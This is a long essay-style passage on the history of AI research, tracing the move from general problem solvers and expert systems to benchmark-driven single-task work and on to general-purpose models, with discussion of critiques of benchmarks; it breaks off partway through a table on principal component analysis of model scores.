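Engineers built most of the famous systems for the tasks they mastered, but the founders of AI had planned something much broader. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the proposal that gave the field its name, asking the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in a summer.

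The field moved away from general intelligence over about thirty years, though hardly anyone decided that it should. General programs had to be prepared by hand for every new kind of problem. Narrow programs gave results that outsiders could see and compare, and the main American funder eventually insisted on these.

### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the first version of the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. They developed it from their earlier program for proving theorems in logic and hoped it would handle a wide range of tasks with a single method, means-ends analysis. This method compares the current state of a problem with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an action that reduces it.

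Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, uses a small example from logic. The task is to turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". GPS has a list of permitted rewriting rules, and a table that gives, for each kind of difference, the rules likely to remove it. Three rules are enough:

| Current expression | Difference from the goal | Rule that removes it |
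|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | The two main parts are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of "and" |
| (if not P, then Q) and R | The left part has "if ... then" where the goal has "or" | Rewrite "if not P, then Q" as "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | |

Sometimes the table suggests a rule that does not fit the current expression. GPS then creates a subgoal to change the expression until the rule fits, and works on that subgoal in the same way. Subgoals can have their own subgoals, and GPS uses a ranking of the differences to help choose which subgoals are worth pursuing.

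This procedure is not specific to logic, so Newell divided GPS into a core, which dealt only with "objects", "operators" and differences in the abstract, and a separate "task environment" for each subject. The core took up 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic environment 2,100, and the environment for a puzzle 900. In the puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two.

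People had to write the task environments by hand, which was the weak point. Newell went through the 18 items in the logic environment to see what GPS would need for trigonometry, and found that it could reuse or do without 13. A programmer would have to write the other five: the ranking of differences, the routines for reading and printing formulas, the list of rules, and the table connecting rules with differences. The programmer would also need to write some 200 instructions for simplifying expressions and decide how to represent minus signs and fractions. Newell warned that this work took an intimate knowledge of GPS. He had chosen trigonometry because it was so much like logic, and chess would have been far harder.

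By 1969 Newell and George Ernst had a version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) that solved eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The problems were all small, and in each case a person had already decided what counted as an object, a difference and a relevant action. Roitblat's complaint that people do the hard part for the machine applies better to GPS than to current models.

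### McCarthy on generality

McCarthy won the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, in 1971. He began the draft of his award lecture, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), by observing that much research had gone into programs for particular activities such as chess. He thought this work worthwhile, but wanted attention given to a general artificial intelligence that could tackle any problem a human can. He could not get the lecture into a form that satisfied him and never published it.

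In 1986, fifteen years after his earlier attempt, McCarthy wrote in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* that the problem was "almost as unsolved as ever". He thought the General Problem Solver (GPS) had failed as a general solver because most problems do not consist of transforming one expression into another, and most of the knowledge people use cannot easily be put into rules for such transformations. He credited GPS with being the first system to separate the handling of goals and subgoals from the subject matter.

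McCarthy described two symptoms of the field's lack of generality. A small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the whole program, and nobody knew how to build a database of common sense that any program could consult. It would hold facts about moving objects, buying and selling, and what people know about their own families. He considered the second problem the key one and wanted to solve it by writing the facts in formal logic, because a fact stated on its own can serve many purposes. Someone who knows that colliding objects make a noise can use this to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to infer from silence that two cars missed each other.

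The difficulty shows up in a sentence as simple as "birds can fly". Penguins can't, nor can dead birds, nor can a bird whose feet are stuck in concrete, and there is no end to the exceptions. Logicians found a partial answer in the late 1970s:

if x is a bird, and x is not abnormal, then x can fly

The program assumes that nothing is abnormal unless the facts at hand imply that it is, so people can add exceptions later without rewriting the rule. But someone still has to think of the general facts, and McCarthy admitted that whenever he settled on some axioms, he could imagine situations in which they failed. He remarked that he might be discouraged from using logic if people with other approaches were having significant success in achieving generality, but in 1986 they weren't.

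### Toy worlds and the Lighthill report

Because researchers could not give a program knowledge of the whole world, some built programs that worked in a very small one. The best-known example is Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from around 1970. It carried out typed English instructions about coloured blocks on a simulated table, and could answer questions about what it had done and why. It combined language, planning and memory, so in one sense it was quite general, but it could do all this because its world contained so little. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert, who promoted such "micro-worlds", acknowledged that almost any statement about one would be false of the real world.

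Researchers expected their methods to work on larger problems. The methods usually didn't, partly because of the combinatorial explosion: the number of possible plans multiplies with every extra step, as the number of positions does in chess. A program that searches through plans can therefore do very well in a toy world and be useless in a slightly bigger one.

The field could continue this way because its main funder asked for little in return. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) describe how the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), funded AI from the early 1960s. The official in charge believed in funding "people, not projects". ARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and for the next three decades the leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon got $2 million to $3 million a year with few conditions. When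 the agency needed a military justification for a project, its own staff sometimes wrote it. Some programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they judged it by how confident the speaker looked and how the other researchers in the room reacted.

This freedom suited people with general aims, but it gave them no way to settle their disagreements. McCarthy thought intelligence was logical reasoning, Minsky thought it arose from many limited modules working together, and Newell and Simon were imitating the steps of human thought. McCarthy said they tended to have "separate empires". With no agreed test, each group showed its own program succeeding at its own toy problem.

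In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI that it had commissioned from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. Lighthill divided the field into three parts: automation for practical purposes, such as reading printed characters; the use of computers to study the brain; and the building of general-purpose robots and problem solvers, which was supposed to connect the other two. He thought the first two could be justified on their own, though both had disappointed people. He found little of value in the third, and gave the combinatorial explosion as a main reason for its failure. In his view, programs did well when their designers put in a lot of knowledge about one narrow problem.

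McCarthy replied that Lighthill had left out the subject of AI, which was how problem solving works in general, whatever the application and whether or not brains do it that way. His reply had little effect on British funding, which fell sharply. Lighthill was right about the programs of his day, but researchers who followed his advice would attach themselves to particular applications and stop looking for the general methods that he thought did not exist.

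### Racing fruit flies

Geneticists learned much of what they know about heredity from the fruit fly *Drosophila*, because it is cheap and breeds quickly. AI researchers came to call chess the drosophila of their field. In *Chess as the Drosophila of AI*, McCarthy (1990) attributes the phrase to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod. Kronrod may have been answering physicists who complained that he was using their computer time for a chess match.

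The historian Ensmenger (2011) explains in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* how the choice of chess affected research. In 1950, Shannon described two ways to program the game. A "Type A" program would examine every line of play to a certain depth, while a "Type B" program would select a few promising lines, as strong human players do. Shannon preferred Type B and expected Type A programs to be slow and weak, but the method he set out in detail, minimax, was Type A.

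Minimax assumes that each player makes the move that is best for them. Suppose White has two moves. Black's replies to the first lead to positions worth +3 or −5 to White, and replies to the second lead to positions worth +1 or 0. Black will choose the lower number each time, so the first move is worth −5 and the second 0, and White should play the second. The program works backwards in this way from the furthest positions it has examined.

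The procedure was simple enough to fit on almost any machine. One version from 1976 took up 1,024 bytes, less than a page of text. Hobbyists could also change the formula for scoring positions without breaking the rest of the program. Most importantly, the procedure improved whenever computers got faster. Type B programs had no such source of steady improvement, and programmers had almost abandoned them by the mid-1970s.

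Chess also had attractions unrelated to intelligence. It had a notation, libraries of recorded games, tournaments, and numerical ratings for players. Ensmenger points out that researchers in language or reasoning had nothing comparable, so chess programmers could show progress every year while the rest of the field was failing to keep its promises. When an MIT program beat Hubert Dreyfus, who had never claimed to be a good player, AI researchers treated the game as an answer to his criticism of the whole field. In 1980, a $100,000 prize for beating the world champion gave people another reason to care only about winning.

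Newell, Shaw and Simon were studying human thought, so they wanted a chess program that chose good moves for the same kinds of reasons people do. Minimax programs searched far more deeply than people do and explained little about how people play. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing, producing some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

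Ensmenger shows convincingly that chess rewarded deep search. His further claim, that chess distracted researchers from more general and productive work, is harder to establish. Much of the work on chess was inexpensive, amateurs did a good deal of it, and researchers working on language and common sense in the same years had serious problems of their own. He also reports that some researchers expected Go to lead to more widely useful methods because minimax worked badly on it. AlphaGo's method did later spread to other problems.

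### Expert systems

From the mid-1960s, a group at Stanford under Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, built programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as long lists of if-then rules. An early program worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Another, MYCIN, inferred which bacterium was causing an infection. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power comes mostly from the subject knowledge it contains and very little from its method of reasoning.

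These expert systems had the same two parts as GPS, a general mechanism and hand-made knowledge, but nearly all the effort now went into the knowledge. A company could move to a new subject by keeping the mechanism and paying specialists and programmers to write new rules. This was a sensible response to the failure of GPS, but it meant work on one subject contributed almost nothing to the next.

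McCarthy pointed out that MYCIN had many rules for getting from symptoms to bacteria, but no way to express that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body, or that anything happens over time. His other example was canning, where a sealed container counts as sterile if every bacterium in it is dead. A program of this type could apply that definition only to bacteria it had listed one by one, so it could never work out that heating a sealed can kills all of them.

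The missing knowledge led to absurd mistakes. Koch and Peterson mention a medical system that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive organs, because nobody had entered a rule connecting the disease with the patient's sex. Businesses had invested heavily by then. In 1984 Minsky and the language researcher Roger Schank warned that the technology was 15 years old and its intelligence limited, but the boom continued for a few more years. When the boom ended, start-ups closed and the unconditional grants stopped. John Makhoul, who worked on speech recognition at the time, told Koch and Peterson that "AI" had become "a dirty word".

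By this stage, the idea of general intelligence had little influence on daily research. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, Newell (1983) wrote that AI proceeded largely by "tackling one task after another", first crudely and then with gradual refinements. He thought one could write the field's history as a geography of the tasks its programs had performed.

### Shared data and shared scores

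In the 1980s researchers still chose most of these tasks themselves and judged their own success. DARPA changed this, starting with speech recognition, which had a particularly poor reputation. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had written in 1969 that speech recognition attracted money much as schemes for extracting gold from the sea did. He accused the field of selling itself through glamour and deceit, and funding had largely stopped after that.

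In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a way to fund speech research without trusting anyone's claims about it. DARPA would set a task, and teams would compete on recordings their programs had not processed before. The team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would get the grant, and every team would have to explain its methods to the others. DARPA called this the Common Task Framework, and the common task method grew out of it.

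Speech researchers usually state such a score as a word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If someone says ten words, and the program gets one wrong and leaves one out, the error rate is 2/10, or 20%. The measure is crude, because writing "a" for "the" counts as much as leaving out "not". But anyone can calculate it, a programme manager can understand it, and no one can lower it by arguing confidently.

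Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, organised the first competition in 1987. According to Koch and Peterson, it had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon's program used hand-written rules. The other, from the company BBN, used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of unseen states, each likely to produce certain sounds and lead to certain other states. The program estimates these probabilities from recordings and looks for the words most likely to have produced a new recording. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's program won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won clearly.

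The contest had settled in two years the kind of question that McCarthy and Minsky had argued about for decades. This was possible because the question was now much smaller, and people could answer it by counting correct words without agreeing on what intelligence is.

The method spread to language processing, document retrieval and computer vision. In the early 1990s Bell Labs released MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that became one of the most widely used datasets in the field. Conferences began to hold their own competitions, some with company sponsors. Journals and conferences came to expect a record score from a new method. Each task had its own data and often its own community of researchers. A young scientist could build a career on recognising digits or parsing sentences without ever having to ask whether the results had anything to do with general intelligence. One of Mark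 Liberman's colleagues in speech research complained that the constant testing was "like being in first grade again", but people took part because money was scarce.

### Did the loss of control speed up progress?

Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because it let outsiders choose its problems and its measure of success. In their account, researchers with ample money and freedom split into rival schools and stalled, and the field advanced quickly once DARPA, and later technology companies, set it specific tasks. They consider this a counterexample to scientists' usual argument that basic research needs freedom because nobody can predict where discoveries will come from.

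They interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced the competitions and researchers who took part in them, and checked the interviews against archives. They also searched 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 in 14 leading conferences for terms connected with five approaches, to estimate how fast papers on each were appearing. Until about 2012, several approaches took turns being popular. The number of papers on deep learning then rose sharply, after a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by more than ten percentage points, while work on the other approaches stayed flat.

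The interviews are good evidence that the competitions changed what researchers worked on and helped them agree. The count of papers supports a different point, that the field narrowed to one approach. It begins six years after the first speech competition, so it can't show that progress was slower beforehand. Computers also became much faster over the same decades and data far more plentiful, and Koch and Peterson themselves say that deep learning won mainly because it could use both. The argument is also partly circular, because benchmark scores are much of the evidence that the field was moving fast.

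The winning methods were also older than the contests they won. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and AlexNet was much like a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989, only far larger. Neural networks were out of favour in the early 2000s, but a small group kept working on them even though they were not the obvious way to a record score. The competitions were very good at showing which existing idea worked best, but they depended on people who had pursued those ideas for other reasons.

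*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's paper, focuses more on how benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks excelled at it. Because the networks were so hard to understand, reviewers had little to judge them by except their scores, which made benchmarks even more important. The paper credits this arrangement with very fast progress but says it also discouraged work on methods with other strengths, such as being easy to explain or needing little data.

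### Researchers who objected

Some of the field's founders and senior figures regretted the change. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nils Nilsson, who had helped develop the robot Shakey in the 1960s, described a shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which were highly competent in one area and useless outside it. He thought the field was about to turn back, and that future general programs would use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. He was more than twenty years early, but his description fits today's chatbots, which can write and run a program when a question requires one.

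Ten years later, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson proposed an "employment test". To pass, machines would have to be able to do the jobs that people do for pay. Nilsson wanted to do this with a single system that people could teach to do any of these jobs, rather than with a special system for each of thousands of jobs. His test would measure the range of jobs machines could do, which no benchmark of the time measured.

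Minsky was ruder, saying in a 2003 speech in Boston that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". He complained that graduate students were wasting years soldering and repairing little robots, and that hardly anyone was working on common sense. His own preferred approaches had not produced general intelligence either, despite generous funding, so his speech is more useful as a description of what the field had stopped attempting than as a guide to what it should do.

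Younger researchers who still wanted to build machines with broad abilities needed a new name for that aim. McCarthy had coined "artificial intelligence" for it, but most people in the field now used the term for programs that did one task, such as filtering spam or playing chess. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about military technology, but the phrase did not catch on. Around 2002 Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel as the title for a book of essays by people who shared the aim. The book appeared in 2007, and the first regular conference on the subject took place in Memphis the next year.

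The group was small, and its members disagreed about methods as much as the Dartmouth generation had. Its influence came mainly through companies. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and OpenAI declared artificial general intelligence its mission in its 2018 charter. Both companies relied heavily on benchmarks and on methods that had done best on them, but their founders still aimed to build general intelligence. This complicates Koch and Peterson's suggestion that commercial tasks, more than any pursuit of general intelligence, brought the field closer to its original dream.

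### One model and many benchmarks

By the late 2010s researchers had begun to combine language benchmarks, as in the General Language Understanding Evaluation of 2018, which included nine. The usual way to do well on it was to fine-tune a separate copy of one trained network for each task, so a high average still came from several specialized models.

In 2020, OpenAI tested GPT-3 differently, running the same network with the same weights on more than two dozen existing datasets, including ones for translation, pronoun puzzles and general-knowledge questions. To set a new task, the researchers wrote an instruction or a few worked examples in ordinary text. With GPS, someone who knew the program intimately had to write new routines, rules and tables for each new subject.

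In September of that year, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released a benchmark designed for models of this kind. It has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and gives the model no training on them beyond a few examples. Guessing would score 25%, and GPT-3 scored about 44% overall. GPT-3's scores on individual subjects ranged from 26% on college chemistry to 69% on American foreign policy.

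## Does research on single tasks hold back general-purpose AI or lead to it?

Researchers now have models that can attempt nearly any written task, but they still do much of their work one benchmark at a time. Critics think this narrows the field, while defenders reply that it led to general-purpose models.

### What a score is good for

Koch, Denton and colleagues explain in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) that a rich institution can pay for a dataset once and let everyone use it. Researchers can then compare two methods by their scores and quickly agree on which is better, without waiting for peer review or for a theory that explains the result.

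Scores also make reviewing easier. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, points out that reviewers who are short of time give too much weight to whatever they can check easily, such as a benchmark result. Its example is the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. That paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was "quite strong enough". It was accepted anyway and became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

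The speech researchers who had complained about the testing came to enjoy it and were soon running the tests themselves after every change to their programs. Mark Liberman compared this cycle to an addictive gambling game, as Campolo (2025) reports in *State-of-the-Art*.

Companies cite benchmark scores when they announce products. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Developers often disagreed about what a benchmark measured. The makers of LiveCodeBench designed it to test programming, but only 54% of announcements presented it that way. Others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence".

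### How few datasets carry the work

Koch and colleagues measured how far researchers on the same task rely on the same few datasets. They used Papers With Code, a website that recorded which datasets a paper used, and calculated a Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, for each of 133 areas of research:

G = (average difference in use between two datasets) / (2 × average use per dataset)

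G is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if an area has ten datasets, and one accounts for 64% of uses and the other nine for 4% each, G is 0.60. That was the median in 2020. Koch and colleagues estimate that G had risen by about 0.11 since 2015, though the rise was less clear in language research.

Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 dataset uses in their data. Researchers also relied heavily on datasets borrowed from other tasks. For example, only 7.5% of papers on generating images tested their programs on a dataset made for that purpose. Borrowing a dataset saves money, but researchers who do it assume that a dataset collected for one task is a fair test of another.

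Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, rated language-model benchmarks by their citations and popularity with programmers, then divided the credit among the institutions that made them. The credit was highly concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.89, and three countries produced 83% of the benchmarks. These figures are rough because the researchers used a language model to identify where each author worked and did not merge different spellings of the same institution.

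Company announcements are much less concentrated. Baack and colleagues found that 63% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements. The most popular benchmark, the 2025 edition of the American school mathematics contest AIME, appeared in 47% of announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. In *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a public collection of test results, the 25 most common benchmarks make up only about a quarter of the runs.

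These studies count different things, so they don't show that concentration has fallen since 2020. They suggest that the old complaint that everyone chases the same few scores applies less to company announcements than it did to research papers. But a developer that can choose among hundreds of benchmarks can report the ones on which its model does well.

### Can a finite test stand for general ability?

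*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that a benchmark cannot measure "general" ability, just as a museum cannot hold everything in the world. The comparison comes from a 1974 children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to do so. It has a room for carrots, a room for things that hang on walls, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

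They accept benchmarks for a specific job, such as transcribing speech, but object when researchers treat a dataset as a measure of vision or language in general. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, took its categories from a database of English words built by other researchers for another purpose. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India. The designers of the General Language Understanding Evaluation asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licences and awkward file formats. A model that does well on the remaining tasks has shown that it can do those tasks. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on the benchmark's successor in January 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI".

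A finite sample can represent something much larger, as a poll of a thousand voters can represent millions if the pollster picks them at random from the whole electorate. Raji and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that no dataset could ever measure general ability because every dataset is finite and comes from a particular place. Their stronger argument is that nobody picked ImageNet's categories or the language tasks this way, and nobody has a list of everything people do with language to pick from.

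In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often test-makers try to establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Their 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78% |
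| Gave some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Picked at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models | 16% |
| Used only data that was easy to get | 12% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of abilities that experts disagree about, such as "harmlessness". Bean and colleagues also show how a convenient source of test questions can mislead. Pupils sit AIME without calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle awkward numbers.

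The review has weaknesses. When two experts judged the same benchmark, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also counts every benchmark equally, including those that hardly anyone uses. Even so, a field that wanted to draw conclusions about general ability would surely sample its test items more carefully than the review found.

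Even a benchmark with good items can have a misleading name. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests measured different things, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't. Accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, ranked the models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did. The tests may be poor at distinguishing abilities, or the abilities may be correlated in these models.

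Higher scores may also make no difference in practice. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed developers who switched to a newer model, Fable 5, and found that they did not merge more work into their projects, despite the model's higher scores on coding benchmarks. The paper suggests that the benchmarks may not represent real work. It also suggests, more simply, that developers mostly hand over easy, clearly described jobs that the older model could already do. In that case, the new model may well be better, but the jobs it is given are too easy to show it.

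### Ideas that score badly at first

Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks have been very effective, and ask what the field loses by relying on them so much. They borrow the biological term exaptation, which describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another. Some of the small bones in the human ear, for example, began as parts of the jaw. Ideas can also find new uses, but only if someone preserves them while they look useless.

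Benchmarks make this harder, because a new method has to compete from the start with an old one that people have spent years tuning. Researchers tried translating with neural networks as early as 1997, but statistical methods scored better until about 2014. Around 2000, neural networks in general looked weaker on benchmarks than support vector machines, which separate examples into classes by finding the widest gap between them. Much of the field switched to support vector machines.

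Lotfi and colleagues describe only ideas that survived, so they can't show how many others were abandoned. They admit this and compare themselves to conservationists, who protect species without knowing which will turn out to be essential. They also can't separate the effect of benchmarks from that of slow computers and scarce data, which would probably have made neural translation perform badly in 1997 however people had judged it.

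One of their examples even counts against them. They credit translation researchers with developing attention, the idea behind today's language models, and say this was possible because those researchers formed a separate community with its own standards. But machine translation was among the first fields to organise itself around shared data and scores. The example therefore supports having many separate contests rather than one, but gives little reason to have fewer contests.

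Lotfi and colleagues respond to people who point to the success of language models by saying that benchmark-driven research has "harvested more than it has planted". This is a fair description of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012 with an enlarged version of an old design. It fits attention less well, because researchers invented attention while trying to improve translation. Lotfi and colleagues worry mainly about whether scores can guide research on making AI safe and understandable, where people don't yet agree on what success would be. Even if that worry is justified, it doesn't follow that scores have held back general ability.

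### Why benchmarks worked anyway

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks the critics are right about nearly everything, but that benchmarks still worked. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) reduces the method to one simple trick, splitting the data into a training set and a test set. Researchers can do whatever they like with the training set and then rank their models on the test set.

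Statisticians advise keeping the test set locked away, because the more often people reuse a test, the more its top scores reflect luck. Suppose a thousand people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The best of them will probably get about 66 right without knowing any of the answers. If everyone then copies the winner and keeps any small change that raises the score, scores will keep rising with no gain in real ability. Machine-learning researchers ignored this advice. They put their test sets on the internet, and people used the popular ones for years. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

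He argues that this did so little harm because rankings hold up much better than scores. For example, three models might score 80%, 75% and 70% on one set of photographs, and 65%, 59% and 52% on another. Someone who relied on the first scores would badly overestimate the second, but would still choose the best model.

Researchers have checked this for the image classifiers of the 2010s. Models ranked in largely the same order on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in only ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. *ImageNot* (2024) ran a harder test with a dataset of messy web pictures, as large as ImageNet but otherwise made as different as possible. It trained the main ImageNet-era designs on this dataset from scratch, and they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

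This is good evidence that the ImageNet contest identified better ways to classify pictures in general, but not that the winners were better at anything else. It also doesn't explain why rankings are so stable, and Hardt himself calls the success of benchmarks more of an observation in hindsight than a scientific lesson.

Hardt doesn't expect the stability to last, either. Developers now train their models on much of the internet, so one model may beat another only because its training text contained more material like the test. His remedy is to give both models the same practice material before comparing them. Benchmarks also now combine many tasks, and combining rankings has the same problems as counting votes.

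For example, suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks. Its average rank is 1.4, against 1.6 for B, so A leads. Now add a weak model, C, which comes last on those three tasks but lands between B and A on the other two:

| | Tasks 1 to 3 | Tasks 4 and 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| Model B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| Model C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how much a point on one task counts relative to a point on another. Hardt's defence is therefore strongest for past contests, which each had one task and one kind of data, and weakest for the benchmarks people now use to compare general-purpose models.

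### What carried over from ImageNet and translation

The networks that won at ImageNet could only sort photographs into a thousand categories, but the methods used to build and train them were useful far more widely. AlexNet's designers trained a deep network on graphics processors, chips made for video games, and after 2012 researchers used the same approach for speech and language. For speech, they needed recordings, transcripts and some changes to the network's design, but not a theory of speech.

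Along with the methods, part of the trained network could carry over to a new task, as long as that task also involved images. Researchers often took a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for another set of images, sometimes adjusting only its last layer. *ImageNot* found that networks with better scores were also better starting points for fine-tuning.

Translation gave the field something more general. Early neural translators squeezed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before they began translating it, and long sentences suffered. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues let the network look back at the original words and give each one a weight according to how much it mattered for the next word of the translation. This is attention. In 2017 researchers at Google built a network, the transformer, that relied on attention throughout. In simplified form, each layer updates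 its description of every word like this:

new description of a word = sum over all words of (weight × content of that word)

The weights add up to 1, and the network learns from examples how to calculate them.

The Google team tested the transformer mainly on translating English into German and French, but nothing in its calculations is specific to translation, or even to language. It can process patches of a picture or the building blocks of a protein in place of words. DeepMind adapted the design for AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Other researchers trained transformers to predict the next word of any text, which led to today's chatbots. Transformers were also much easier to enlarge than the networks they replaced, which probably mattered as much as their flexibility.

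The 2017 translation systems could only translate. Anyone who saw one produce good German and expected it to answer questions about chemistry would have been wrong about that system, but within a few years, systems with the same design and different training could answer them.

### Methods that stayed narrow

Research on a single task doesn't necessarily produce general methods. The search methods used in computer chess also work for other two-player games, but much of the effort went into hand-tuning a scoring formula that applied only to chess.

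What separates these cases is where the knowledge of the task came from.

| Method | Where it proved itself | What people had to supply for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Search with a hand-tuned formula | Chess | A new formula, written by experts, and a task that resembles a game |
| Expert-system rules | Diagnosis, chemistry | Hundreds of new rules |
| AlphaZero's self-play | Go, chess, shogi | The rules, an exact way to score success, and new training |
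| Deep networks for images | ImageNet | New labelled examples |
| The transformer | Translation | New examples of almost any kind |

The methods that spread furthest got nearly everything specific to the task from the data, so people could move to another task by changing the data. Methods stayed narrow when people had built the task-specific parts in by hand. The researchers' intentions mattered less. Newell and his colleagues meant the General Problem Solver to be general, but it stayed narrow, while the Google team presented the transformer as a better translator, and it spread to many other tasks.

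Engineers could have worked out what a second task would require for Deep Blue in 1997 and for AlexNet in 2012, so this test does not depend on hindsight. It is more useful for ruling out methods than for predicting which will succeed. Support vector machines also learned from data and worked on many tasks, and anyone who applied the test in 2000 would have thought them at least as promising as neural networks, but today's general-purpose models did not develop from them.

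The historical evidence is fairly strong that single-task research helped lead to general-purpose AI. Contests convinced a sceptical field that deep networks worked, and research on translation produced the design that language models use. The evidence that single-task research held the field back consists mostly of ideas that succeeded late. Nobody knows whether a field with fewer contests would have reached general-purpose AI sooner. The one long trial of that arrangement ran from the 1950s to the 1980s, when computers were much slower.

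### What researchers and the public expect

Engineers who build a separate system for each task plainly don't share the public's tendency to expect that a machine that does one thing well will do others. If they did, they would try using one system for several tasks before building more. DeepMind's staff, for example, never supposed that AlphaGo could hold a conversation.

People also expect success at one task to bring the field closer to general intelligence, and many researchers agree. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, called recognising objects the "north star" of computer vision, meaning a goal that would guide the field towards visual intelligence as a whole. Someone can build a system that does only one thing and still hope, without contradiction, that the method behind it will do much more.

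The contradiction has also weakened since companies began to use one model for many tasks. A team that works on mathematics one month and programming the next, often with training exercises built for each, may now be improving the same model both times.

Whether success on one task justifies hope for more general AI depends on the method, but people usually see only the result. Nobody who only watched Deep Blue and AlphaGo win their matches could have told which program's method would spread to other tasks.

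## Do the abilities of today's general-purpose models rise together?

Researchers have run hundreds of general-purpose models on the same benchmarks, and models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Spearman found the same pattern in schoolboys. The pattern is usually stronger in models than in people, but its cause is much less clear. A model near the top of most rankings can still fail at tasks almost any adult can do.

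### From a table of scores to a single number

The data are a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Here is an invented table with four models:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Sum | Maths minus coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
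| C | 60 | 80 | 140 | −20 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 140 | 20 |

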